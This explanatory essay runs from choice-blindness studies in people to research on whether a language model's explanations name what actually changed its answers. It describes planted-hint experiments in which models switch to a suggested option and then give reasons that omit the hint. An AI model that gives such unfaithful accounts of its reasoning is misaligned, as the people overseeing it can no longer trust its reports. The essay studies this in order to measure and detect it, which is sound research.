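Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group's explanations left something out. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that an individual's explanation was wrong. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive woman in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

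People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% including those they reported later. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, which the researchers call *choice blindness*. Some cited features that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

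Detection rates in later studies vary widely. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compared sad faces with neutral ones, and *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* swapped the identifications people had made of a person. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) replaced the card trick with a computer screen.

| Study | What people chose | Noticed at once | Noticed at once or identified later |
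|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions* | Neutral faces | | 34% |
| | Sad faces | | 18% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness* | Identifications | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| | Faces | 60% | 72% |

Grassi and colleagues suspected that people notice more swaps than they mention. After the experiment, they told participants about the swaps and asked which pairs had been affected. Participants correctly picked out 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 29% of the unreported face swaps. The figure for faces is probably too low, because participants also forgot almost half of the face swaps they had reported. Participants' pupils widened after swaps they didn't report, as pupils do when people are surprised. Many participants later said they had thought that they pressed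 the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

So "blindness" is often the wrong word, at least when the experiment is run on a computer. People may be even more reluctant to contradict an experimenter who has just handed them a photograph. Of the ten people who reported no swaps of colour photographs, eight admitted that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, though they knew they hadn't chosen it. Their explanations were still fluent, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a real reason, whether or not the speaker believes it.

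### Does a language model's reason name what moved its answer?

A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain themselves, so it could easily do what Nisbett and Wilson described and produce a plausible reason for an answer that had another cause. The basic test resembles the stockings study:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question is which planet has the most moons, and the model answers Saturn.
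2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the cue is a sentence about a Stanford professor who thinks that option is right.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested option, here Jupiter.
4. Read the explanation. If it credits Jupiter's strong gravity and leaves out the professor, it has omitted what probably changed the answer.

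Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised this kind of test in 2023 by showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out a cue that influenced its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) also describes hints changing how often a model gives each answer, even when its reasoning never mentions them. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models often used a hint without acknowledging it when it was a bare answer, but were more likely to mention one written as an equation. This may be because a model has to work through an equation in writing before it can use it.

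Counting mentions is a rough measure. A model may mention the professor only at the end, when it compares its finished answer with the hint, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer. A model may also switch answers by chance, just as some students would have said "Tide" anyway. Researchers can account for this by asking the question many times with and without the hint.

It is hard to generalise from planted hints to ordinary causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general ones. The planted-hint test may also stop working as models improve, because a model that can answer correctly won't follow a wrong hint, so there will be no influence for its explanation to omit.

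### Predicting the next answer

In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a test called *counterfactual simulatability*, which doesn't need a planted hint. It measures whether a model's explanation lets a reader predict how the model will answer changed versions of the question. Suppose a model predicts that Maria will leave her firm, and explains that badly paid people who work overtime tend to leave. A reader would then expect the model to predict that a colleague with the same profile but no overtime will stay. If the model predicts that the colleague will leave too, the explanation has misled the reader, even if it sounded sensible.

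The changed question has to stay close to the original. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and cites their weights as the reason. This explanation doesn't help a reader predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model assigns to the bill.

Readers can often predict a model's answers without any explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which used five language models as readers, therefore measures the share of wrong predictions that explanations correct:

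$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If readers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Among 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The changed cases were mostly real records, such as those of patients or employees, that differed from the original in at most two features.

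Explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the models predicted people's incomes, these misleading explanations were more common if a person's education or occupation changed, but not if their sex, race or age did. This is evidence against hidden social bias as the cause. The models apparently had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

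The study also compared the model's own explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer, a test similar to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. The other models' explanations helped readers less, even when the other model was stronger. This counts as self-knowledge by the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people, but it doesn't show that the model observed its own computation. A model that has learned to treat overtime as important will tend to mention overtime in its explanations and also rely on it in the next case, just as Maria can know that she hates traffic without having watched herself decide.

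### Running the model again

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the causes of odd behaviour in realistic conversations, without planting any. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function that produces random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range, although the code doesn't use them that way. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with these names, but in 1 of 30 when the researchers' system renamed the inputs "a" and "b". "Upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it, which supports the explanation that Gemma relied on what the names suggested.

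A language model can answer the same question 30 times from the same starting point, with no memory of the earlier attempts. Researchers can therefore find out what influenced a particular answer without asking the model for its reasons. Psychologists can't repeat the stockings experiment this way with one person, because someone who has chosen a pair remembers it. They have to compare different people and can learn only about averages.

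Researchers can also rerun part of a model's reasoning. This reasoning usually comes before the answer and can affect it, unlike the explanations in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, which people gave afterwards. *Thought Branches* restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and checks how the final answers change. If the share of answers that follow a hint jumps after one sentence, the hint probably took effect there. If the share rises slowly, the hint more likely had a small influence at many steps.

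Looking inside the network has so far been less useful for predicting how a model will behave. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Opus could also use one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity in words. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. One tool described the feature as causing the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

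The tools in this test could only read the network's activity. Researchers can learn more by changing that activity, as Yu and colleagues did, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded such methods because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

They also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. The training improved predictions on kinds of prompt it had not covered, including questions with planted hints. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Explaining is the more valuable skill because it can reveal a cause nobody had thought of testing. Anyone who already suspects a cause can test it by changing it and running the model again.

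A complete investigation like the one into Gemma's mistake costs about one or two dollars. That is cheap for a bank that wants to know why a model advised against Maria's loan, but too expensive to repeat for every answer a chatbot gives, so most users will still have to rely on the model's own explanation.
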